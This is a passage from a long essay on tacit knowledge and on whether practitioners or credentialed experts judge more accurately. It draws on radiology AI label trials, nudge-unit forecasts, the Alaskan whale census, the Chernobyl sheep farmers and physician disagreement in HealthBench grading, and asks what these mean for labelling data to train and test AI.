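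Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes science can explain this kind in principle. Very little of it gets into a label. A doctor who taps a patient's chest can record that it sounded dull, but a student can't learn from the record how hard to tap or what dullness feels like under the finger.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on living among the people whose standards apply. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He says that nobody will make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". A label can record the baker's verdict on one loaf, but if customers' tastes change, the label will be out of date and nothing in the data will show it.

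*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact with one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. That may well be right, but a developer would still have to keep going back to practitioners for new labels, whether the standard belongs to the group or to many individuals who learned it from each other.

### Being able to do the work and being able to talk about it

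Raters mostly read and write, so it matters how much of a job someone can learn through language alone. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the language of those who do it. Collins and Evans argue that a person who spends long enough talking with practitioners can come to understand the work well enough to make technical judgements as good as theirs, without being able to do any of it. The strong form of their hypothesis is that no test using language alone could tell such a person from a practitioner.

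Collins tested this on himself after nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves. He answered questions alongside a real physicist and passed as one. The test excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious differences in style. Collins and Evans call the strong hypothesis a "bold conjecture" that may be wrong.

They also show how demanding this fluency is. In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether a four-kilometre detector would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, so the extra length would make the detector sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, an arrangement of the light that the big detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that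 the new arrangement could add noise, though he thought it would be the boring kind that engineers can fix. Collins and Evans warn that a clear popular account makes readers feel they understand such a debate, though few of them could have thought of Collins's question.

If they are right, a rater needn't have done a job to label it well. A cardiology professor who had spent years talking with ward nurses might well pick answer B. A professor who had only read about discharge planning might feel just as sure while missing most of what the nurses know. It also follows that a written benchmark tests interactional expertise at most. A high score on questions for electricians shows that a system can discuss wiring, but finding out whether it can wire a house would require watching it do the work.

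### Five tools in one radiology department

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital, which they call Urbanside, as it examined the labels behind its AI tools. They observed 31 meetings about the tools, conducted 22 interviews and followed 23 managers. The managers were board-certified radiologists, and most still read scans every day or every week, so the credentialed experts and the practitioners were the same people. The conflict was between two kinds of knowledge that each of them had. Know-what is the diagnosis a radiologist writes down, and know-how is the practices she uses to become sure enough to write it.

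The managers picked five tools, largely on the strength of published accuracy. The usual measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then ran a trial of each tool against labels of their own:

| Tool | Developers' reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
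|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist's opinion |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
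| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's revisions | One senior neuroradiologist |

None of the five tools met expectations. The brain tumour tool drew an outline that included half the scalp. But when the managers put one of their own labels on the screen, they found it patchy too, and began to argue about how each of them would have drawn it. Lebovitz and colleagues quote the dismayed managers but give no scores for the trials, so we can't tell how far short the tools fell.

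### Bone age

To estimate bone age, a radiologist compares an X-ray of a child's hand with images in a medical atlas, finds the closest match, and gives an age in years and months. A large difference from the child's real age can be a sign of a growth disorder.

The developers' labels were averages of three radiologists' answers. If the three say 10 years, 10 years 6 months, and 11 years 6 months, the label is 10 years 8 months, which none of them said. The label doesn't show that their answers spanned 18 months, or why. Radiologists use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Further testing can do little to settle who is right.

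In the trial, the tool's answers often differed from the average answer of the two Urbanside radiologists. One manager wondered whether the hospital's radiologists had learned a slightly different standard from the one in the tool's training data. Another had earlier wanted to know whether the developers' labels came from experienced specialists or college students. She now admitted that she had no idea how good her own department was, and doubted whether its opinions were a good way to train or test a machine.

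The trial exposed the problem because a second group of specialists had produced different numbers for the same kind of image. But it compared one set of opinions with another, so it could show that the tool's results differed from Urbanside's but not that the tool was wrong.

### Mammography

The mammography tool took a single mammogram, circled the areas it classed as malignant, and scored the image for malignancy. Its developers reported that it had beaten radiologists' AUC by 0.11. The managers then discovered that the radiologists in the developers' study had seen only the current image, so that they would have the same information as the software. "It's not even close to real practice," one manager said. Radiologists always compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and their profession considers it malpractice not to.

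*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article by the same researchers, lists what else radiologists do when there is no biopsy. They follow changes over several appointments, look at ultrasound and 3D images, examine the patient, and consider her age and family history. If they are still unsure, they order more images. A rater who has to choose between "malignant" and "benign" on the spot can't do any of this.

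The two accounts conflict on where the labels came from. The 2021 paper lists biopsies, while the 2023 article describes a panel of radiologists who each judged a single mammogram. The correct answers probably came from the biopsies, and the human scores that the tool beat from the panel. If so, the labels were fairly good, but the developers had compared their tool with radiologists who couldn't use all their know-how and so did worse than they should have.

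The hospital's own trial had a different weakness, which was that the label for most cases was one radiologist's opinion, a worse standard than a biopsy. One manager reported many cases where the tool was wrong and many where the radiologist was. Another said it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result missed a cancer, but the trial's follow-up lasted three months. The managers had no satisfactory way to tell whether the tool or the radiologist was better.

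### How much of the missing know-how was tacit?

Labels leave out less of what practitioners know than the study's language suggests. The 2023 article sets out most of what radiologists do with a difficult mammogram in a couple of sentences. That knowledge is explicit, and the developers hadn't given the tool the earlier images or the family history. Urbanside could also have written down which bone age atlas it used. The tacit part is what remains, such as how much weight to give a slight change since last year in a woman whose mother had breast cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues call all of this know-how, but developers can supply the explicit part fairly easily, especially now that models can take in written notes and several images at once.

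The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers thought their existing methods were so uncertain that even a flawed tool might help. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the scans, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers had relabelled one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal" to suit how they would use the queue. The two breast tools stalled, although their developers had used the labels closest to real outcomes. The managers seem to have cared less about the quality of the labels than about how much harm a mistake could do and how good their existing methods were.

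### Can a model learn what nobody can state?

One objection is that machine learning doesn't need anyone to state what they know. Developers of older expert systems had to write down experts' knowledge as rules, and many of those systems failed because the experts couldn't supply it. A classifier needs only cases and answers. Software trained on labelled photographs now recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, without anyone having had to explain how they tell one face from another.

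The objection is right that a model may still be able to learn what people can't state. But the examples have to contain what the practitioner was responding to, and the labels have to follow a reasonably stable standard. The mammography tool had no earlier images for comparison, so even a million single mammograms would not teach it to detect that a shadow had grown since last year. In the bone age case, the labels didn't follow a stable enough standard.

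Recent work tries to put experts' tacit knowledge into words rather than only imitate their decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses language models to infer the knowledge behind experts' decisions and write it out for novices, and reports that this helps pass the knowledge on. The shock experiment makes this result less surprising. Its subjects named the wrong syllables, but anyone with a record of the syllables and the subjects' reactions could have named the right ones. But an account that fits an expert's decisions will also fit her mistakes, and a novice who learns from it will learn those too.

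*Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (Wolter and Haag, 2026) describes a system that uses experts' edits. When an expert corrects a term in an AI-generated draft or changes its emphasis, the system infers what the edit implies about the subject and saves it for later sessions and other users. Wolter and Haag evaluated the system with experts who revised research questions drawn from academic papers. An edit contains far more information than a label. If the nurse crosses out answer A's table of tablets and writes in the ward's phone number, she shows what was wrong with the answer and what to do instead.

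*KnowPilot* (2026) simulates dialogues with experts and stores the results for reuse. It reports that language models then do better on specialised tasks. Dialogue seems best suited to relational knowledge, which people can state when asked.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, are more sceptical. They accept that models trained on human writing come much closer to being part of a society than earlier AI did, but they doubt that this extends to what experts say aloud and don't write down. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard method of detection. They recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations seemed to come from a small circle of people citing one another, and the style seemed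 off.

A model could check several of those things, such as the author's record. Collins and Thorne point out that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, but a classifier can learn a threshold that nobody can state, given enough papers that physicists have labelled. Their argument about timing is stronger. While members of a field are still deciding what they think, many of their views exist only in conversation, so a model can't train on them. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up once people have written those views down.

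If that is right, practitioners have more to lose than professors, who publish what they think. Nurses, for example, pass on much of what they know at the change of shift, and most of it is never written down.

### Can "tacit" hide a mistake?

Good and bad diagnosticians both say, "I can't explain it, but I know." Lebovitz and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, note that professions use their know-how to gain legitimacy and ward off outside challenges. They also note that radiologists sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice. That defense may be fair, but it doesn't make the diagnosis right. The researchers recommend testing AI tools, at least in well-established fields, against something closer to experts' "practically acceptable performance". If the profession alone decides what is acceptable, the test won't catch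 errors that its members share.

Ryle's and Polanyi's accounts both allow claims to tacit skill to be tested. For Ryle, people show that they know how to do something by doing it well. Polanyi's witness can't describe the face, but others can check whether he picked the right man. Developers can likewise test practitioners' answers on calibration questions without asking for reasons. Where no such questions exist, as with bone age, an appeal to tacit skill deserves much less weight.

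### Recordings and outcomes

Developers can collect more than labels. A screen recording of a radiologist at work would show which earlier images she opened and when she asked for another view. Ryle thought that people learn skills from examples and corrected exercises, and developers can give a model both. But these may not convey the whole skill. Polanyi observed that even when a motion study breaks a skill into its movements, a learner who has mastered each one still has to discover the knack of putting them together. A recording also can't show what the radiologist noticed and dismissed without touching the mouse.

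A model trained on outcome labels such as biopsy results can pick up signs that radiologists don't use. One Urbanside manager believed the mammography tool already did this with image texture. But most patients never have a biopsy. In the discharge case, a readmission record would show whether the old man came back to hospital, but not what the nurse had said to his daughter.

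## When practitioners and credentialed experts disagreed and the facts came in, who was right?

When practitioners and credentialed experts disagree about something that a third party can later measure, neither group is right every time. People tended to judge well where they had made the same kind of judgement many times and learned how each one turned out, and neither a degree nor a job title guarantees that experience.

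### When does experience produce skill?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying opposite kinds of intuition. Klein studied professionals who judged well, such as firefighting commanders. A commander usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if he foresaw no problem. Kahneman studied judgements that went wrong, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

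Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They think an intuitive judgement deserves trust only if the setting contains valid cues, meaning observable things that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

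Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers took them through particular cases and worked out which signs they relied on, including some that nobody had published. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a specialist who reasoned from adult patients would have misread them.

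A stock trader, by contrast, gets plenty of practice and fast feedback but has no valid cues, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information could have predicted it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked" for other settings, where the feedback is misleading. His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave typhoid to the people he had picked out, and every new case would have made him more confident.

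Both conditions apply to a task, not to a person or profession. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, physicists and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges. Credentials don't explain the division, since livestock judges and physicists both did well. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but not on signs of fraud. The ward nurse from the discharge example may be good at spotting patients who will muddle their tablets, because some of them are back on her ward within days, but she gets no such feedback on which patients will be alive in five years.

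It is hard to know in advance whether a setting has valid cues. Kahneman and Klein base their conclusion that nobody can forecast political events far ahead partly on the repeated failure of highly educated experts to beat ordinary newspaper readers at it. Anyone who reasons like this after each result can explain every success and every failure. The condition about feedback is easier to check beforehand, because a developer can ask a rater how often and how soon she finds out that she was wrong. Asking how confident she feels is much less useful, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is scant and poor.

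### Does a good reputation predict accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the experts their peers respect are the accurate ones. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants ranged from novices with modest training to people with 40 or more years of experience or over 200 publications.

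The participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for about a minute. Each then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in a test on the workshop's subject. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others. The test had five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, for example from experiments not yet published. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They then saw each other's estimates, most discussed the differences, and everyone answered again in private.

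The ratings were remarkably consistent. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94. Status also rose with years of experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84), and less dependably with qualifications and publications. But status said little about who would do well on the test. In this table, a positive correlation means that people with higher status were more accurate (the paper scores errors, so its signs are the other way round):

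| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the groups were small. A correlation needed to reach about 0.4 in the largest workshop and 0.55 in the smallest to be significant, so the tests could easily have missed a modest advantage. The average over the six workshops is about 0.2 in both rounds, which suggests that higher-status participants may be somewhat more accurate, but a correlation of that size leaves about 96% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

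The study doesn't show whether practitioners or credentialed experts were more accurate, because Burgman and colleagues compare accuracy only with status, which mixes experience with credentials, and do not report separate figures for each. They also tested estimates of quantities, and someone who estimates numbers badly may still manage an outbreak well. All the participants had some relevant training, so the result is no evidence that laypeople would have done as well.

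Every group became more accurate on average in the second round. The average of a group's second answers was about as accurate as the answers of its highest-status member, or more so, although in the risk analysis workshop that member was slightly ahead. In the frog workshop, the correlation between status and accuracy changed from negative to positive because several of the most experienced people improved a lot once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. They may have known more all along but misread the questions, which could equally happen to a professor or a nurse labelling data from an ambiguous instruction sheet. We can't tell how much of the general improvement came from talking and how much from seeing other people's numbers and moving towards them.

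Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to find out who is accurate, and mention proposals to weight experts by their measured accuracy. Of the 124 participants, only one refused to have their answers used.

### Who could forecast what a government letter would do?

Government "nudge units" test small changes in how officials approach the public, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without forbidding anything or changing people's financial incentives much. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial run by two large American units. They analysed the 126 trials they could compare, which covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government hoped by 1.38 percentage points, from a base of about 17%.

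They also asked 237 people to forecast that average. The median forecasts differed greatly between groups:

| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.00 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.50 |
| Practitioners in nudge units | 28 | 1.95 |
| *Actual average* | | *1.38* |

DellaVigna and Linos call the practitioners "almost perfectly calibrated". That is generous, since the practitioners' median estimate was about 40% too high, but they were much closer than the least experienced researchers, whose median estimate was more than three times the real figure.

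The practitioners may have already seen many of the results. Both units recorded every trial in an internal registry whatever the outcome, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in a paper. As far as DellaVigna and Linos know, the units had not calculated an overall average, but staff who had watched many letters produce a gain of one point or none could have estimated it from memory. So the forecast shows that practitioners had learned from a fairer sample, not that they understand behaviour better than professors do.

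The researchers' sample was badly skewed. In the 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average effect was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a study without a statistically significant result was about a tenth as likely to reach a journal as a study with one. A professor who kept up with the literature would therefore have seen mostly successes. The feedback was plentiful but misleading, a mild version of the typhoid doctor's problem. In the published version of *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) attribute about 70% of the gap in average effect between the journal trials and the nudge units' trials to this selection.

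When the survey asked for the average effect in the journals, the practitioners did worse than the forecasters as a whole. Their median estimate was 3.3 points, compared with 6 for all forecasters and an actual journal average of 8.7. However, when DellaVigna and Linos corrected the journal average for selective publication in their 2020 analysis, it fell to about 3.2. The match may be a coincidence, because the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.9. But a developer who used the published average as ground truth would have scored the practitioners lower for what may have been the better estimate of how well those nudges worked.

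A forecaster can also know the average without being able to tell which of two letters will work better, a task closer to what raters do when they label pairs of answers. The survey showed each forecaster three of 14 nudges. Forecasts were only weakly related to the real effects, and the relationship was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters, though 14 nudges are too few to settle the matter.

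Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed the forecasts for the 14 nudges, grouping forecasters by how many trials they had run. Even the most experienced group overestimated the effects by 2.2 points on average, and its advantage over the others was not statistically significant. This suggests that running a few trials isn't enough to forecast accurately. The groups don't separate nudge-unit staff from everyone else, however, so the finding is compatible with the practitioners' good forecast of the average.

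Bowen also examined a study in which 90 practitioners from behavioural-science companies forecast how much 53 nudges would increase visits to a gym. On average they expected 2.5 extra visits a week. The nudges produced about one extra visit every six weeks, so the practitioners would have done much better by assuming that nothing would work. A possible explanation is that nudge units routinely compare the people they write to with a control group, while a consultant may see only that a client's figures went up. Bowen's data can't test that explanation, but they show that "practitioner" covers people with very different records of learning from their mistakes.

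### The whales under the ice

Each spring, bowhead whales swim past Point Barrow in northern Alaska, where Iñupiat crews have long hunted them for food. In 1977, the International Whaling Commission banned the hunt. US government scientists had reported fewer than 1,000 bowheads in the stock, and hunters struck 111 whales that year. The commission soon replaced the ban with a quota, so the number of whales still mattered to the hunters.

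According to *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, an account by the North Slope Borough, the hunters' own regional government, scientists thought the migration stopped when the leads (channels of open water in the sea ice) closed. Whaling captains told them that the whales kept going under the ice, where observers couldn't see them. A bowhead can break the ice with the top of its skull to breathe. Harry Brower Sr., one of the senior captains, said, "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting."

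Instruments could settle this disagreement because it was about a fact. The borough's biologists, who took over the census in 1982, listened for the whales with underwater microphones. The North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* describes how they located a whale from the slight delays between its call reaching one microphone and the next. Observers could see about four kilometres from their perch on the ice, while the biologists tracked whales under the ice as far as 20 kilometres from its edge. The commission agreed to correct the counts for closed leads and distant whales, the estimates roughly doubled, and the quota rose.

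The 1977 count missed whales under the ice, and it also missed many that a better-organised watch could see. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* reports that about 3,700 whales passed within view of the observers in the seasons with the best data, several times the 1977 figure. Population growth can't account for the difference. Zeh, George and colleagues (1991), in *Rate of Increase, 1978–1988, of Bowhead Whales, Balaena mysticetus*, estimated growth of 3.1% a year. At that rate, 1,000 whales in 1977 would have become about 2,100 by 2001, but the count that year was 10,470, according to the North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census*.

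The captains had learned where whales go by hunting them every spring, and a crew that waited in the wrong place would soon find out. But no hunter sees the whole stock, so they had no comparable feedback on its size. They could tell the scientists that the count was too low and why, but working out by how much required microphones and statistics.

The hunters also had an obvious interest in a higher number, and some scientists worried about what would happen if the hunters were mistaken. Mitchell and Reeves (1980), in *The Alaska Bowhead Problem*, called the hunt "a risk of unknown magnitude" to a depleted stock. Given what the scientists believed in 1977, their caution was reasonable. But they wrongly assumed that whales they couldn't see weren't there, even though people who had watched those whales for decades were telling them otherwise.

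### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. In June, the government banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that the ban at first covered more than four million sheep and that the last restrictions ended in 2012, after 26 years.

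The scientists had a clear reason for forecasting three weeks. Lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Early samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a measure of radioactivity), against a limit of 1,000, so a lamb that took in no more caesium would have fallen below the limit in about a week. The scientists assumed that the soil would trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass. This was true of the lowland clay soils they had based their model on, but in the acid, peaty soils of the hills the caesium stayed mobile, so the grass took it up and the sheep kept eating it.

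Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria about how the official experts had treated them. Two of the farmers' objections proved correct. Scientists had spread the mineral bentonite on fenced plots to test whether it would reduce caesium in the sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

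The farmers were right about sheep and grass, which they observed every year. People sometimes say they also understood the caesium better than the scientists did, but Wynne's account doesn't show that they predicted how it would behave in peat. Credentialed experts disagreed among themselves about the caesium's behaviour. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and had warned the government at the time, but that physicists' ways of thinking dominated the official advice. Because they said this afterwards, it is weaker evidence than a written warning from 1986 would be. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* confirms that the ministry's advice rested on studies of lowland farmland.

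The farmers were also partly right about where the caesium came from, although they had little direct evidence. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination over much the same hills. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, which was about two to one in fresh material from Chernobyl and ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. Both the farmers who thought none of it was from Chernobyl and the scientists who had cleared Sellafield completely were wrong.

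Nobody can see or smell caesium, so the farmers couldn't learn from experience to judge where it came from. When Wynne asked why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy that followed the 1957 fire. They had 30 years' experience of how reliable official statements about Sellafield were. This gave them good reason to withhold trust, but no way to work out how much of the caesium came from each source.

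The restrictions ended because of work that the farmers couldn't have done alone. In 2010 and 2011, the Food Standards Agency commissioned surveys of sheep and calculated how much radiation people would receive from eating the lamb. Even those who ate the most would receive no more than about a fifth of the usual reference level of one millisievert a year.

### When a formula beat the clinician

Practitioners have often been less accurate than formulas that researchers fitted to earlier patients' outcomes. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, and found the formulas more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein describe a 2000 review by William Grove and others of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies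 and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

These studies compare two ways of using what is known about patients. The clinician uses trained judgement in each case, while the formula applies a fixed rule checked against outcomes. The clinicians had credentials as well as experience, so the studies don't show that professors outperform practitioners.

Clinicians lose partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He calculated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 scores, and built a formula from those weights. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way every time. By the same logic, a model trained on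 one nurse's labels could become more accurate than the nurse if her mistakes are random, but it would still copy any mistake she makes every time.

Poor feedback is another reason. Therapists may see within the hour whether a remark has upset a patient, but feedback on their long-term predictions is late, sparse and ambiguous. The outcomes that formulas predicted much better included suicide attempts and length of psychiatric hospitalisation. Even prompt feedback on treatments can mislead. A doctor sees a patient recover after taking a drug but never sees how the same patient would have done without it, so he could prescribe a useless drug for decades and watch most patients get better. The ward nurse likewise knows which of her patients came back, but not which of them would have stayed at home if she had given them answer A.

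Knowing the rule doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, how many people they would recruit for various experiments. The statisticians followed their intuition and chose badly. They neglected rules they certainly knew, a failure Ryle would have recognised.

Formulas also have narrow uses. Kahneman and Klein note that building one requires the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that won't change much. The officials who fenced in the Cumbrian sheep had no records of similar cases, and a farmer's warning was the best information available.

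Who turns out to be right depends partly on the comparison researchers choose. Klein's school usually compares professionals with the best people in their field, while Kahneman's prefers a comparison with the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be much more accurate than a trainee but less accurate than a formula given the same information. A developer who has no formula and is only choosing between raters would be right to hire that clinician.

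### How typical are the famous cases?

We can't estimate how often practitioners are right from the stories about whales and sheep, because people retell them for their surprising endings. Suppose that practitioners win 20 out of every 100 disputes, and that someone writes up half of those wins but only one in twenty of the credentialed experts' wins. Readers would then find ten cases in which the practitioners were right and four in which they were wrong, and might conclude that practitioners usually win.

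Both accounts give reason to suspect this kind of selection. The North Slope Borough lists several other claims whalers made to biologists that surveys later confirmed, such as that the spring migration comes in three groups, but none that surveys contradicted. Wynne set out to explain why farmers distrusted official science, and he did not count how many of their predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein admit to the same bias in their own fields, where one school finds errors more interesting and the other prefers to study successes.

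Burgman and colleagues, DellaVigna and Linos, and Grove's review are less open to this problem because they report results for whole groups of people or studies rather than a single memorable dispute. But Burgman and colleagues didn't separate practitioners from credentialed experts, Grove's review compared people with formulas, and DellaVigna and Linos's nudge survey included only 28 practitioners. To estimate how often each side is right, researchers would have to list disputes before anyone knew the answers and then follow up all of them.

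## Who sets the standard in medicine?

When developers test medical AI, they usually ask physicians what a good answer looks like. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations. Most physicians are practitioners as well as credentialed experts, so a nurse who disagrees with the benchmark is disagreeing with people who have both kinds of authority. The physicians also disagree with one another, and researchers have measured how often.

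### How HealthBench turns opinions into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. An AI model checks whether a reply meets each criterion. A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned.

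Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives an example conversation with a 45-year-old woman who has diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to settle the dose with her doctor. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that does everything right scores 22 out of 22. If it doesn't address her fear, it scores 16, or 0.73, and if it also invents clinical information, it scores 8, or 0.36.

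The physicians' opinions affect the scores through the choice of criteria and points. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context and 8% communication. The long answer A, which the cardiology professor preferred for the old man going home with heart failure, would probably do well on such a benchmark. The nurse's answer B would earn some points for asking whether he has bathroom scales, but lose points for whatever it left out.

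OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Without AI, they scored 0.13. The company's models of April 2025 scored 0.49, and physicians who could use those models scored 0.48. The physicians working without AI probably scored low because few physicians type long replies for a living and a rubric favours replies that cover every item its writers thought of, not because they are bad at medicine. Physicians evidently ask for quite different things in a rubric than they write when someone asks them a question.

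### How often do physicians disagree?

To check the AI judge, OpenAI had physicians grade some replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement records whether one reply met one criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with a criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of these cases, so when they disagreed there was no majority. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

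The physicians' agreement is weaker than it sounds because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who ticked at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases, so the agreement beyond chance is a little under 0.4. All 34 criteria came from a set that OpenAI compiled because physicians strongly agreed on them. But physicians can agree that a reply should ask for missing context and still disagree about whether it has done so. They disagreed 30% of the time on criteria of that sort.

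Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide the variance in the labels by source. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for 2.4%, and differences between the criteria they were applying accounted for 15.8%. They attributed the remaining 81.8% to the individual case.

That last figure includes more than disagreement. The model has no term for the individual reply, so the remainder also includes replies that plainly failed a criterion and that both physicians marked as failing. The published figures can be used to separate the two roughly. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance between them within a case is half of that, or 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. So about 60% of the variance is disagreement between physicians judging the same thing. Differences in overall strictness explain only about 4% of that disagreement.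 When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by finding and dropping the harsh ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that specialists agree more within their own field, but their test was weak. They had no record of the physicians' specialties, so they inferred each one from the kind of case the physician graded most often. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell within the inferred specialty, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

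### Missing information

Missing information had a much clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately recorded what made the conversation uncertain, if anything did:

| What made the conversation uncertain | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

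The odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high when context was missing or wording was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. The odds were 0.39 in the first case, equivalent to a 28% chance of disagreement, and 0.15 in the second. Genuine ambiguity did not change the odds of disagreement.

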